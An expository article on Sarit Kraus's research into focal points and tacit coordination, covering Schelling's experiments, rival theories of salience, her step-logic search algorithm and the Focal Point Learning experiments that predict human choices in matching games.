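# Sarit Kraus on focal points and tacit coordination between humans and machines

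## Focal points and why payoffs alone cannot pick one

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that stands out, so people who must make the same choice without communicating tend to pick it. Matching choices in this way is called tacit coordination. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea of focal points around 1960, and economists and philosophers have argued ever since about why they work. Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asked the more practical question of how a program can make the same choice as a partner it cannot talk to. She worked on this first with Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University and Maier Fenster, and later with Rosenschein and Inon Zuckerman, then a doctoral student at Bar-Ilan. *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster, 2000) dealt with programs that must coordinate when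 communication is poor. *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) dealt with programs whose partner is a human.

Kraus and Rosenschein described situations where machines need focal points in a workshop paper in Steiner and Müller (1991), *Pre-Proceedings of the 3rd European Workshop*. In one, robots working on Mars lose radio contact and have to find each other, but they knew too little about the terrain to choose a meeting place beforehand. In another, a robot cleaning an auditorium finds something a visitor left behind and has to put it where the owner will look the next day. The designer of such a machine may not know who the partner will be or what the scene will look like, and cannot give both parties the same rule.

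### The matching game

The simplest form of the problem is the matching game. Two players have the same *n* options, and each picks one without knowing the other's choice. If they pick the same option, each gets 1, whichever option it is. Otherwise both get 0. In the payoff matrix below, the rows are the first player's options, the columns are the second player's, and each cell gives the two payoffs.

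| | a | b | … | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | … | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | … | 0, 0 |
| **…** | … | … | … | … |
| **n** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | … | 1, 1 |

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) tried several such games on what he called an "unscientific sample" of people. In one, two partners each divide $100 into piles A and B, and each wins $100 if their divisions match. Pile A can hold any whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, so there are 101 equally good ways to win. Two players choosing at random would match once in 101 tries. But 36 of Schelling's 41 respondents split the money 50-50, so two people drawn from that group would match more than three times in four.

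An even split is the only one with equal piles, but being unique is not enough to make a split focal, because other splits are unique in other ways. Kraus and Rosenschein point out in Steiner and Müller's volume that 10-90 is also special, since both piles then hold a square number of tens and the first is the smaller. They even single out 16-84, because among pairs of twentieth-century election years whose last two digits add up to 100, only 1916 and 1984 had winners with surnames of the same length, though nobody expects a partner to think of that. On their account, an option is focal because the other player is more likely to find it than the alternatives, so whether it is focal depends partly on how much effort it takes to find.

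Schelling also asked people to write down a positive number, with a prize if everyone wrote the same one. Two-fifths wrote 1, the smallest, even though they had infinitely many numbers to choose from. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a similar task on a 3 by 3 grid, where most people check the centre square and so match much more often than the 1 in 9 expected by chance. They credit the task to Schelling, but it is not among the nine puzzles of this kind in his book.

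Schelling's map puzzles show how a unique landmark helps people meet. Two parachutists land in unknown places with identical maps and must find each other. On a map with a river and a single bridge, 7 of 8 respondents went to the bridge. On another, with one house and many crossroads, all eleven people who chose the house met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one. What people know about their partner also matters. When told to meet a stranger in New York City, but not where, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling thought this might reflect where his respondents lived, in New Haven, Connecticut.

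### Why the payoffs do not help

Standard game theory bases its recommendations on payoffs, so the names of the options and the order in which they are listed should make no difference. In the $100 game, swapping the names "50-50" and "37-63" for both players leaves the payoff matrix unchanged, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any argument for 50-50 based only on the matrix is therefore an equally good argument for 37-63, and the same is true for each of the other 99 divisions.

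Looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone, does not narrow the options either, because every cell on the diagonal is one and they all have the same payoffs. If the theory must yield a single recommendation and treat all options alike, it can only be to choose each option with probability 1/*n*. Two players who follow it will match with probability *n* × (1/*n*) × (1/*n*) = 1/*n*, the same as without a theory. Sugden makes this point for two options in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, where the supposedly rational players meet half the time and people who follow their instincts can do better.

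Kraus and Rosenschein argue that players cannot rely on tacitly agreeing to choose the top left cell, because the matrix is each agent's private notation for a situation. Nothing guarantees that two agents lay out the same situation in the same way, so one agent's winning cells may be scattered about the other's matrix. Schelling had noticed that people who look at the same printed matrix do beat chance, but the printing gives them first, middle and last rows, which are themselves labels.

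Some of Schelling's bargaining puzzles illustrate the same point with numbers. In one, two people each write down a claim on $100, and each gets their claim if the two add up to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must cover a tax of $25. Each writes down a share, and each pays the full $25 if the shares fall short. Apart from the sum at stake, this is the same game, yet 7 of the 10 people with the lower income and 5 of the 6 with the higher one divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. The players' interests also conflict in these games, unlike in a matching game, but the incomes moved the focal point without changing any payoff.

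Schelling concluded that people habitually use the names and pictures that the matrix leaves out, and that rational players should. Suppose one player names a card from a pack of 52 and another guesses it. If the first player wants the guess to fail, he should draw at random, but if both want it to succeed, a random draw leaves them with only a 1 in 52 chance. Schelling wrote that how well players can use such details "cannot be discovered by reasoning a priori."

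### People who try to match and people who just answer

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put such open questions to two groups under controlled conditions, asking them, for example, to name a year or a mountain. One group had to match the answer of an unseen partner, while the other had no reward for matching. Janssen's (1997) survey of the field, *Focal Points*, reports the results as a coordination index, the probability that two participants picked at random gave the same answer. In the group trying to match, the index was 0.80 for a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. It was much lower in the other group.

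That gap rules out the simplest explanation, that everyone writes the first thing that comes to mind (primary salience) and people with a common culture have similar minds, since the two groups would then have scored alike. Two other explanations remain. A player may guess what comes first to the partner's mind and choose that (secondary salience). Or a player may look for the selection rule most likely to produce a match if both followed it, which the experimenters named Schelling salience. Schelling's own question about numbers fits the second account well. People who simply pick a number say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1, which is too many favourites for any of them to be a reliable match, while a rule such as "take the smallest" leaves only one answer.

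The same three researchers also tried to find out which rules people use. Each player saw a board with two squares in fixed places and a number of circles, and had to assign every circle to a square, hoping that their partner would make the same assignments. The researchers named three candidate rules in advance: closeness, equality, and accession, a term from property law for acquiring what is joined to something one already owns. The rules made a prediction in eight of the ten games, and in seven of those the predicted assignment was the most common. Zuckerman and colleagues later reanalysed the results and found that accession explained very little of them. In the other two games the rules gave no prediction, but the players matched almost as often, so they must have been using something the experimenters had not thought of.

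### Three accounts of prominence

The philosopher David Gauthier made the first attempt to fit this into a formal theory, in *Coordination* (1975). He imagines a traveller from Leicester who has told a friend in London that her train arrives at 12.05. When it is too late to write again, both realise that two trains arrive then, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Meeting is worth 5 to each of them at either station, and missing each other is worth 0. Both know that the Midland line carries more passengers, so St Pancras stands out, but that fact is not in the payoffs and Gauthier's rational players may not act on it directly. They may, however, redescribe their choice as one between seeking the prominent station and ignoring prominence, which means picking a station at random. If both seek, each gets 5. If either ignores prominence, they meet half the time,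 for an expected 2.5. One equilibrium is now better for both players than any other, so by Gauthier's principle of coordination each should seek the prominent station. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected, as Janssen reports, that a player who can seek the prominent station can also seek the other one. Two players who both do that also get 5 each, so there are again two equally good equilibria. The objection is weaker with three options than with two, because players who avoid the prominent one still have two to choose between.

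The economist Michael Bacharach began from what a player notices. Suppose two people must mark the same shape on a page that has nine triangles and a circle. A player who cannot tell the triangles apart has three options: pick any shape, pick any triangle, or choose the circle. If both players take the same option, they match with probability 1/10, 1/9 or 1 respectively, so the circle is the best choice. In a harder case there are ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain. Everyone sees the colours, but a player notices the grain only with some probability *v*, which Bacharach calls its availability. If both players choose a yellow block, they match half the time, because they cannot tell the two yellow blocks apart. A player who notices the grain and chooses the wavy block matches only if the partner has noticed it too, which has probability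 *v*. The wavy block is therefore the better choice if *v* is above 1/2, and a yellow block is better if *v* is below 1/2. The theory also explains why players can fail to match. If *v* is 0.7 and the players notice independently, then in 42 games out of 100 one player chooses the wavy block while the other, who has not noticed the grain, picks a yellow one.

*A Theory of Focal Points* (Sugden, 1995) separates the game from the way each player describes it. Each player has a private description in which the options carry labels, assigned by a partly random process outside the player's conscious control. The player chooses a decision rule, which picks one label for every description that might come up, and the players should follow the rules that serve them best together. Whether their choices match depends on how closely the two labellings agree. The rule "take the odd one" never fails if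 the same object always strikes both players as the odd one out, but it does no better than a random pick if what strikes one player has no connection with what strikes the other.

### What a program would still lack

Zuckerman and colleagues accept that these theories justify the answers people give, but complain that they do so only after the event. Suppose a program faces the ten blocks with a human partner. Under Bacharach's theory, it should choose the wavy block if *v* is above 1/2, but the theory does not supply *v* or identify grain and colour as the features to consider. If most people then choose the wavy block, *v* must have been high, and if they choose yellow, it must have been low. The theory can therefore accommodate either result afterwards, but cannot predict which will occur. Zuckerman and colleagues add that such theories leave out social convention and culture.

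The theorists had already seen much of this. Janssen wrote in 1997 that almost any choice can be made to look rational unless someone measures availability separately from the choices. Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi had just tried to measure it that way, using earlier experiments with the same subjects and the subjects' written reports, and the theory did quite well with those measurements. The complaint about culture is too strong in Sugden's case, because by Zuckerman and colleagues' own summary, he held that psychological and cultural factors shape the labels, though his theory does not specify what the cultural factors are.

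The two camps also focused on different questions. In his essay on Gauthier, Sugden separates what prominence is and how players recognise it from how they then reason and whether that reasoning is rational. Gauthier and his successors worked mostly on the reasoning. Schelling doubted that a general theory of recognition was possible and treated recognition as closer to an art. Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006), in *Finding the key*, defend him on this, arguing that his account contains a sound theory of how rational players coordinate even though it is not a deductive system. The reasoning is also still disputed. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, consider it well established that people coordinate on focal points, but think that how they do so has not been firmly established.

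A program that has to choose before it knows its partner's answer needs explicit rules for recognizing a focal point. Kraus and her co-authors therefore wrote down general tests of prominence, such as being unique, central or extreme. They first built these tests into a search based on step-logic, a logic that counts reasoning steps, and later used them to train programs on choices people had made.

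## Programs that search for focal points, 1991 to 2000

A workshop on multi-agent systems in Kaiserslautern, Germany, in August 1991 opened with Kraus and Rosenschein's first algorithm for finding focal points. Their paper comes first in the proceedings, which Steiner and Müller edited. According to Rosenschein's Hebrew University page about his early research, his group introduced Schelling's idea into artificial intelligence.

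In one of the paper's examples, robots on Mars lose radio contact. Kraus and Rosenschein added that one of the workers there might be human, and that a robot should then act in a "natural" way that the human could anticipate. They expected a search for focal points to produce such behavior because it resembles how the human would think. They did not test this, and their work up to 2000 dealt with programs that coordinate with other programs.

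### Rival focal points

An option can already be unique in many ways, and a passing remark can make it unique in another. Kraus and Rosenschein retell two of Schelling's variations on the $100 game. In one, a player shouts "60-40!" on the way to a private booth. In the other, the host tells both players that he is advising each of them to choose 37-63. Neither division was special before, but each can now compete with an even split because it is the only one that a player has shouted or that the host has recommended.

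Kraus and Rosenschein left communication for later work, but they built their algorithm around the problem of competing options. To favour the option that is easiest to find, the algorithm had to keep track of effort. Classical logic cannot do this, because a statement either follows from the premises or does not, however long the proof. They therefore used step-logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, Michael Miller and Donald Perlis had developed to describe reasoning that takes time.

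### Reasoning one step at a time

In step-logic, a step is roughly the time an agent needs to draw one inference. The statement Now(*i*) records the current step, and *i* goes up by one when the step ends. During each step, the agent takes in any new observations and applies all its inference rules at once, but only to what it believed at the previous step, so it cannot use a new conclusion until the next step.

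Suppose that at step *i* an agent knows that c271 and e99 are white houses, that e31 is a house, and that all white houses are big. At step *i* + 1 it concludes that c271 and e99 are big. It draws no conclusion about e31 because it does not know that house's colour. If it also had a rule that big houses are visible from the air, it could not apply that rule to c271 until step *i* + 2. The step at which the agent reaches a conclusion therefore measures how much reasoning it took.

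The focal point program starts with a list of objects, called Term, and a list of properties, called Pred. Both lists are finite but can grow. Objects join Term when the agent observes them or when a rule generates them. For example, a robot may see a second bridge, or a rule may add 1 to a number to get the next number. Term contains only the objects the agent is considering at the time. An agent may know that there are infinitely many positive integers but consider only those from 1 to 500.

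At the first step, Pred contains single properties and their negations, such as "red" and "not red". The program adds every pair of these at the second step and every triple at the third. If several things are red and several are houses, there may still be only one red house, which the program can find at the second step. Ten properties and their negations make 20 entries, which can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so each further step makes it more likely that any given object will be unique in some respect.

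Another list contains functions, which let the program consider things related to an object. If Smith, Jones and Brown are all famous, fame doesn't single out any of them. But if only Smith is known to have a famous father, the function "father of" makes Smith stand out. The program combines functions in pairs and then in triples, just as it combines properties.

Some facts, such as that 5 is less than 6, are so easy to work out that storing them would be pointless. Kraus and Rosenschein let the program treat these as already known. They accepted that what counts as easy depends on the machine. A computer with special chess hardware, for example, might check at once whether a position can be reached from the current one.

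### Four rules for finding candidates

At each step the program applies four rules to its current lists.

| Rule | An object is a candidate if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | it is the only one known to have a property | the only bridge the agent knows about |
| Uniqueness complement | it is the only one not known to have a property | John, when the agent knows that everyone else is a Democrat |
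| Centrality | the other objects lie symmetrically around it | 50 in the range from 0 to 100 |
| Extremeness | it comes at one end of an ordering | 1 in the range from 1 to 10,000 |

Written formally, the uniqueness rule applies to a property *P* in Pred at step *i* − 1 and an object *x* in Term at the same step. If

*P*(*x*) ∈\* Facts(*i* − 1), and *P*(*y*) ∉\* Facts(*i* − 1) for every other *y* in Term,

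then at step *i* the program concludes Unique(*x*, *P*, *i*). Facts(*i* − 1) is everything the agent believed at the previous step, and the asterisk extends this to facts that it can easily compute.

The rule requires that the agent not know *P*(*y*) to be true, but *P*(*y*) need not be false. A robot that has seen one bridge will treat it as unique even if there is another over the next hill, and will stop treating it as unique once it sees the other. The uniqueness complement depends even more directly on ignorance. John, who is a Democrat like everybody else, stands out only to an agent that does not know his party.

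Kraus and Rosenschein thought that these rules covered Schelling's examples well, but did not present the rules as complete. The rules usually leave several candidates, because the program accepts any object that satisfies at least one of them. In the $100 game, a program that compares the sizes of the first pile would find 0-100 and 100-0 extreme and 50-50 unique. Two programs choosing at random among these three would match one time in three, which is far better than 1 in 101 but much worse than Schelling's respondents did.

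### Choosing between candidates

To narrow the list, the program searches to a fixed depth, discards any candidates that no longer satisfy a rule, and keeps the one it found earliest. The partner may not search as deeply, so a candidate that stood out at the first step and still does is the one the partner is most likely to have found too.

Suppose two agents must name the same positive integer and start by considering those from 1 to 10,000. At first, 1 and 10,000 are both extreme, as the smallest and largest numbers. As the search extends to 10,001, 10,002 and beyond, each new number replaces the previous one as the largest, while 1 remains the smallest. The program chooses 1 because it has been extreme throughout the search. This was also the most common answer among Schelling's respondents.

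The program records when it found each candidate, which it treats as an object together with the property that makes it stand out. Suppose a bridge stands out as the only bridge, loses that status when the robot sees another, and later stands out again as the only wooden bridge. The program counts it as found at the later step, because the second bridge completely cancelled its original uniqueness. Kraus and Rosenschein also considered giving weight to the share of the search during which an object stood out, or giving early steps more weight than late ones, but did not develop these ideas.

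Choosing the earliest candidate does not help when several appear at the same step. For example, suppose one house is big and red, one is small and red, one is big and white, and one is small and white. A program that uses only size and colour finds no candidate at the first step, because no house is unique in either property. At the second step, when the program checks pairs of properties, all four houses are unique. Kraus and Rosenschein suggested that a program could rank the rules, for example by preferring unique objects to extreme ones, but that does not help here because all four candidates come from the same rule.

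Schelling's election puzzle shows a different difficulty. Five candidates received these votes in a first round: Robinson 29, Jones 28, Smith 19, Brown 15 and White 9. Each voter now votes again, and wins money if the person they vote for is elected, but does not otherwise care who wins. Robinson has the most votes and White the fewest, so the program identifies both as extreme at the same step. White is more isolated than Robinson, since White is six votes behind Brown and Robinson is only one ahead of Jones. Yet Kraus and Rosenschein note that people in Schelling's experiments tended to choose Robinson.

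They explained this by relevance to the action. Having the most votes matters more than having the fewest when the aim is to pick a winner. Similarly, being tall is relevant when choosing a basketball player, and being short when choosing a jockey. If two people must pick the same helper to move furniture, and the group contains one swimmer and one person with blond hair, both are unique, but being able to swim is more relevant to physical work. The 1991 algorithm has no rule for relevance, and they left the details for later. This is a serious gap in a general method, because a program without information about elections or furniture has no basis for these preferences.

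### Adding payoffs

The 1991 rules also don't account for how much each option is worth. This doesn't matter in a matching game, where every match is worth the same, but two robots might prefer one meeting place to another. Kraus and Rosenschein had suggested that decision theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability and value, might suit such cases. In 2000, Kraus and colleagues developed a method based on decision theory alongside the one based on step-logic.

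The expected value of choosing an option is the probability that the partner will choose it, multiplied by the payoff for matching there. Suppose meeting at a bridge is worth 1 and meeting on a hill is worth 3, perhaps because the robots have work to do there. If one robot thinks its partner will go to the bridge with probability 0.6 and to the hill with probability 0.3, the bridge has an expected value of 0.6 and the hill 0.9, so the robot should go to the hill. If its partner reasons the same way, the hill becomes an even better choice.

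The 1991 algorithm would send an agent to the bridge if it found the bridge first, whatever the payoffs. A designer could add a rule about payoffs, but decision theory already includes them in every calculation. Kraus and colleagues claim this as an advantage of the decision-theoretic method, which they say incorporates the agents' utilities (the value they place on each outcome) more naturally.

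They consider step-logic better at modelling how hard solutions are to find. The calculation about the bridge and the hill starts with both places already listed and a probability assigned to each, so it does not show how the robot found them or whether a partner with less time would have found the hill. Step-logic represents that search directly. Decision theory can account for thinking time, and by 1991 other researchers had used it to decide how long a program should think when it faces a deadline. But the designer then has to describe the effect of thinking time separately, while in step-logic time is part of every inference.

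When all payoffs are equal, as in a matching game, the calculation favours the option the partner is most likely to choose. The quality of the program's choice then depends on how accurately it estimates those probabilities, and it still needs some test of which options stand out to make the estimates.

### What the simulations showed

Fenster, Kraus and Rosenschein published their first experimental study, *Coordination without Communication*, in 1995, and it was reprinted in 1997 in the anthology *Readings in Agents*, according to the Hebrew University page. The study used computer simulations to examine whether focal points would be useful in practice. In 2000, Kraus and colleagues reported simulations of both their methods in randomly generated settings and concluded that focal points can be an effective rule of thumb for coordination. Generating the settings at random makes it less likely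 that the designers chose scenes that happen to suit their rules.

Zuckerman and colleagues describe a game from the 2000 paper in which two robots had to choose the same object from a small set with various properties. The paper's algorithm, which was tailored to this game, arrived at focal points in a very high percentage of cases. Zuckerman and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the 2000 paper, nevertheless call the results "not very surprising". They argue that two agents running the same algorithm will necessarily reach the same solution. They add that the approach was not hard-wired.

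The objection is a strong one, because two identical robots with the same map can meet by following any of many arbitrary rules, such as "go to the most northerly object" when one object is farthest north. A high success rate between two copies of a program therefore does not establish that uniqueness or centrality is a good test of prominence, or that a partner with a different design would make the same choice.

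But "necessarily" is too strong, because the same algorithm can give different answers when it starts from different information. In Steiner and Müller's volume, Kraus and Rosenschein had listed three cases to cover in the full version of their paper. In the simplest, both agents have the same knowledge, including how deeply each will search. If the depths are equal, the algorithm must give both agents the same set of candidates. If the depths differ, a small change to the algorithm has the same effect. For instance, the agent that can search further could stop where its partner has to. Even then, two agents that choose at random from the shared set may choose differently.

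In another case the agents share all their knowledge except how deeply the other will search. In the integers example, an agent that stops after one step has both 1 and 10,000 as candidates, while one that continues drops 10,000 and keeps 1. If the agent that stopped early picks between its two candidates at random, they will match only half the time. Kraus and Rosenschein proposed to examine the conditions under which such agents would still reach the same focal point.

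The hardest remaining case for their approach is when both agents can eventually deduce the same things but store their knowledge in different forms. Suppose there are three houses, one red and two white, along with two red barns and a grey well. One robot's basic properties are "house", "red" and "well". It finds the well at the first step and the red house at the second, when it combines "red" with "house". The other robot's basic properties are "house", "red" and "red house". It finds the red house at the first step and the well at the second, as the only object that is neither red nor a house. Each robot keeps the candidate it found first, so they go to different places every time, even though they see the same scene and run the same algorithm.

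Step-logic therefore only partly solves the problem of which features a player will notice, which Bacharach's theory left open. It fixes the order in which the program notices features, but that order depends on the properties its designer chose to start with. This may not matter for two robots from the same factory, but a human partner has no list of starting properties for the designer to copy. Zuckerman and colleagues thought programs had most to gain from using focal points with people, who already seem to reason about them.

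## Learning which option a person will pick, 2007 to 2011

A human partner does not run a copy of the program, and in the situations Zuckerman and colleagues considered, both the partner and the scene may be new each time. The designer knows what kinds of objects the scene will contain, but not how they will be arranged. The program therefore has to predict what a stranger will pick in a new layout.

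Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein proposed in 2007 that programs learn from examples which option a person will pick. They gave people many randomly generated matching games, recorded their answers and trained programs to predict them. Their paper was titled *Using Focal Point Learning to Improve Tactic Coordination in Human-Machine Interactions*, where "tactic" means "tacit". They published a fuller account online in 2010 and in print in 2011.

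Zuckerman and colleagues expected poor results from the obvious approach, which is to train a learning algorithm on a raw description of each game and the option the player picked. No known theory predicts people's choices in these games, and two people may choose differently in the same game. Social, cultural and psychological factors make the choices noisy, and so can a player's experiences before or during the game. The program must also learn from many people, because it has to work with a partner it knows nothing about, and this is considerably harder than learning one person's habits.

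Before training begins, their method, Focal Point Learning (FPL), replaces the details of each game, such as the colours of the squares or the ages of the candidates, with how well each option does on a few general tests of prominence. The learning algorithm uses only these results.

### Turning a game into scores

Two of the tests, centrality and extremeness, come from the search programs of the 1990s. Both can apply to position or value, so the tallest object and the last one in a row may both be extreme. Singularity replaces the two older uniqueness rules and favours options that differ from the rest in colour, arrangement or cultural meaning. It can be a matter of degree, whereas the 1991 uniqueness rule was pass or fail.

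Firstness, which is new, favours the option that is first in a list or closest to the player. It assumes that both partners see the same list or start from the same place. Kraus and Rosenschein had refused to assume this about the cells of a payoff matrix, but it was true of the games in these experiments.

The program scores each option on each of the four rules, so a game with three options becomes 12 numbers, however long its original description was. A person first has to decide what each rule means in a given kind of game. The program can then convert any number of games of that kind by itself.

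An option's focality value is the average of its scores. If *R* is the set of rules and *v*(*r*, *c*) is the score that rule *r* gives to option *c*, then

*FV*(*c*) = Σ *v*(*r*, *c*) / |*R*|,

where the sum runs over all the rules in *R* and |*R*| is the number of rules. The focality difference of a game is its highest focality value minus its second-highest. A small difference marks a hard game, because at least two options stand out almost equally. In 2007 the researchers called this quantity the "focality ratio", although it was already a subtraction.

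Suppose two players each pick a number from the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13, and each wins $50 if their numbers match. Zuckerman and colleagues award points as follows.

| Option | Centrality | Extremeness | Firstness | Singularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) | 2 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (only three-digit number) | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (only one-digit number) | 2 |
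| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (odd, only prime) | 2 |

The number 100 scores highest, with 3 points, and the focality difference is 1. Both figures are based on total points, although the formula uses an average. Dividing by four, the number of rules, would give 100 a focality value of 0.75 and reduce the difference to 0.25, without changing the order of the options.

The result depends heavily on which singular properties the designer includes. Without the test for the number of digits, 15, 100 and 13 would tie on 2 points each. Zuckerman and colleagues accept that other interpretations and weights would give different values, and advise choosing properties that most people would notice. Scores that do not settle the choice can still rule out an option such as 18.

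### Three games for people

Pick the Pile is a simplified version of agreeing on a meeting place. The board is a five-by-five grid of white, yellow and red squares, with a starting square and three identical piles of money. Players had to pick the pile that most other people playing the same board would pick. Zuckerman and colleagues put the game on a website, advertised it in AI forums and mailing lists, and asked each visitor to play only one session of ten boards. They collected about 3,000 games from over 275 people around the world.

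A pile scored for centrality if it lay directly between the other two. It scored higher for firstness if it was fewer horizontal and vertical steps from the start, and higher for singularity if its square was a rarer colour. Extremeness seemed irrelevant here, so every pile got the same score for it.

On one board, 7 of the 25 squares are yellow and 12 are white. A pile on a yellow square three steps from the start scores 0.75 for firstness and 1 − 7/25 = 0.72 for singularity, which the researchers round to 0.75. A second pile, on a white square two steps away, scores 0.875 and about 0.5. A third, on a white square three steps away, scores 0.75 and about 0.5. No pile lies between the others. The researchers average only firstness and singularity here, which gives focality values of 0.75, 0.6875 and 0.625. The yellow pile scores highest, but by only 0.0625, so this is a hard board. If people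 care more about distance than colour, they will choose the nearer white pile, and a program that gives both rules equal weight will predict the wrong pile.

In Candidate Selection, 82 first-year students saw lists of five random candidates for an unspecified position and had to vote for the same one as an unknown partner from another class. The lists gave each candidate's sex, age, height and profession. The first candidate in each list scored for firstness and the third for centrality, while the oldest or tallest could score for extremeness. A candidate's singularity was the average of their scores on the four traits. The only woman among five, for example, scored 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 on the sex trait.

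In Shape Matching, 78 students saw rows of seven shapes, each a circle, rectangle or triangle, and tried to mark the same shape as their partner. The rules favoured the shapes at the ends and in the middle of the row, and any rare shape. The researchers offered money in both classroom games, because people coordinate less well when they have little reason to try.

They then compared three programs. The domain data agent learned from raw descriptions of the games, and the FPL agent learned from the scores. The FP agent learned nothing and picked the option with the highest focality value. For training, the researchers used two common algorithms: a decision tree, which classifies a game through a series of simple tests, and a small neural network. They trained on a random two-thirds of the games and tested on the rest. A program was correct if it picked the same option as the human player,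 or as the majority if several people had played an identical game.

### What the scores added

FPL did best in all three games. Its lead over the domain data agent was statistically significant in each of them (*p* < 0.01).

| Game | Options | Chance of a correct random guess | FPL's gain over the domain data agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the Pile | 3 | 33% | 28 percentage points |
| Candidate Selection | 5 | 20% | 22 percentage points |
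| Shape Matching | 7 | 14% | 18 percentage points |

Zuckerman and colleagues summarise these results as a correct classification rate 40 to 80% higher for FPL than for the domain data agent. This is a relative gain, so the figure is larger than the gain in percentage points. For Pick the Pile, *Combining Psychological Models with Machine Learning to Better Predict People's Decisions* (Rosenfeld, Zukerman and colleagues, 2012) gives rates of 40% for the domain data agent, 48% for the FP agent and 65% for the FPL agent. Going from 40% to 65% is a gain of 25 points, or 62.5% of the original rate. The gain in the table is slightly larger, at 28 points, perhaps because 65% is a rounded figure. The paper's text puts FPL's rate at "more than 65%".

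The lower end of the 40 to 80% range is hard to reconcile with the later results. The domain data agent was only 5 to 10 points above chance in each game, so gains of 28, 22 and 18 points would all be at least 64% of its rate. The same range appears in the 2007 paper and fits that paper's figures better. The gains there were 30, 21 and 14 points, and the shape game had rows of three to seven shapes.

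In Pick the Pile, the FP agent used the rules alone and beat chance by 15 points without seeing any human answers. The domain data agent learned from about 2,000 games but beat chance by only 7 points. Training on the scores added another 17 points to what the rules achieved alone, because the algorithm could learn how much each rule mattered in that game.

The focality difference worked as a measure of a game's difficulty. Zuckerman and colleagues divided the Pick the Pile games into six groups by focality difference, and FPL's success rate rose with the difference, reaching 75% in games between 0.3 and 0.35 and 78.3% in those above 0.35. The FP agent did no better than random guessing when the difference was low. A program can calculate the difference before it chooses, so it could in principle identify a game in which it is likely to fail.

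In Pick the Pile, using scores also cut training time from 4 hours to 3 minutes. The neural network needed 100 inputs for the raw board but only 36 for the scores. The scores produced a smaller decision tree, which a designer could easily turn into a list of rules. Scores do not reduce the number of inputs in every game; a row of seven shapes, for example, takes 14 inputs in raw form and 42 as scores.

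Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that FPL's advantage grows with the complexity of the game, because complex scenes give people more ways to invent their own rules. For instance, a few Pick the Pile players had looked for patterns in the randomly coloured squares. The gains in points increase with complexity, but the relative gains do not seem to. Pick the Pile also had the fewest options and far more players than the other games, so comparing the games cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

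### Changing the board

The researchers tested whether programs trained on one kind of board would work on another. They gave programs trained on Pick the Pile two altered versions of the game without retraining them. Both versions had four black-and-white textures instead of the three colours, and one also had a board of 6 by 4 squares. A new group of 85 students supplied the human answers.

Changing only the colours had little effect on any program's accuracy. When the board's shape changed too, the domain data agent did no better than random guessing. FPL lost about 5 points but was still right about 62% of the time, and the FP agent was right about 45% of the time. The domain data agent probably did badly because it had learned about particular squares, whose positions shifted when the rows changed length. Distance from the start and rarity of colour mean the same thing on a board of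 any shape.

Two other variants made the task harder, and the researchers collected new answers and trained new programs for them. In one, 200 students had to agree on one of the eight squares other than the starting square on a 3 by 3 board. There were no piles, and each square showed a tree, grass, stones or a lake. FPL was right about 34% of the time and the domain data agent about 16%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. FPL's 18-point gain over the domain data agent was smaller than its 28-point gain on the simpler board. This counts against the idea that gains in points grow with complexity, although there was less training data here.

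The other variant was a shape game with three to seven shapes in a row. FPL reached 49%, against 37% for the domain data agent and 38% for the FP agent. Random guessing would score between 33% with three shapes and 14% with seven.

### Recorded answers and live partners

No one in these experiments played with a program, although Zuckerman and colleagues describe their programs as coordinating with people. The programs had to predict choices that people had already made while trying to match other people. If people would choose the same way with a machine, the correct classification rate is also the rate at which person and program would match. But people who know their partner is a program may try to guess what a program would do, and the recorded answers don't reflect that.

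The researchers also do not report how often two human players matched each other in these games. They point out that people do not always succeed, which makes FPL's results more impressive, but without a figure it is hard to judge how close the program came to the best possible result. If 60% of people choose one pile, 30% another and 10% the last, a program that always picks the most popular pile will be right 60% of the time, and no program that sees only the board can do better. Two people chosen at random from this group will match only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A program could therefore match people more often than they match each other and still be wrong in many games.

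Zuckerman and colleagues also do not say that they kept training and test games separate by player. They divided the games at random, so a website visitor who played ten boards could have contributed to both sets. The main test was therefore not clearly a test on new players, although the programs had no information about who had played which game, which limits how much they could gain from the overlap. The altered boards are better evidence of how FPL performs with new players, because it kept most of its accuracy there with a new group. The researchers also adjusted the networks until they got the best results, and do not mention reserving separate games for that purpose. This may have made both trained programs look somewhat more accurate than they would be in use.

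The comparison with raw data favours the FPL agent, because a person had already designed it to consider distance and rare colours. The domain data agent had to discover that these mattered from strings of bits and a couple of thousand examples. Its failure shows that the hand-written rules are valuable when data is scarce, but it is little evidence of what a program with far more experience could learn without them. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, including Kraus, found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that general-purpose language models often coordinate as well as people or better without any training on the games.

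Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the best rules for a new game, and do not claim that theirs were the best. They consider adapting the rules simple and intuitive. That seems right for a row of shapes, but a rescue site has many more properties that might count as singular. Even in the list of five numbers, leaving out one property turned a clear winner into a three-way tie.

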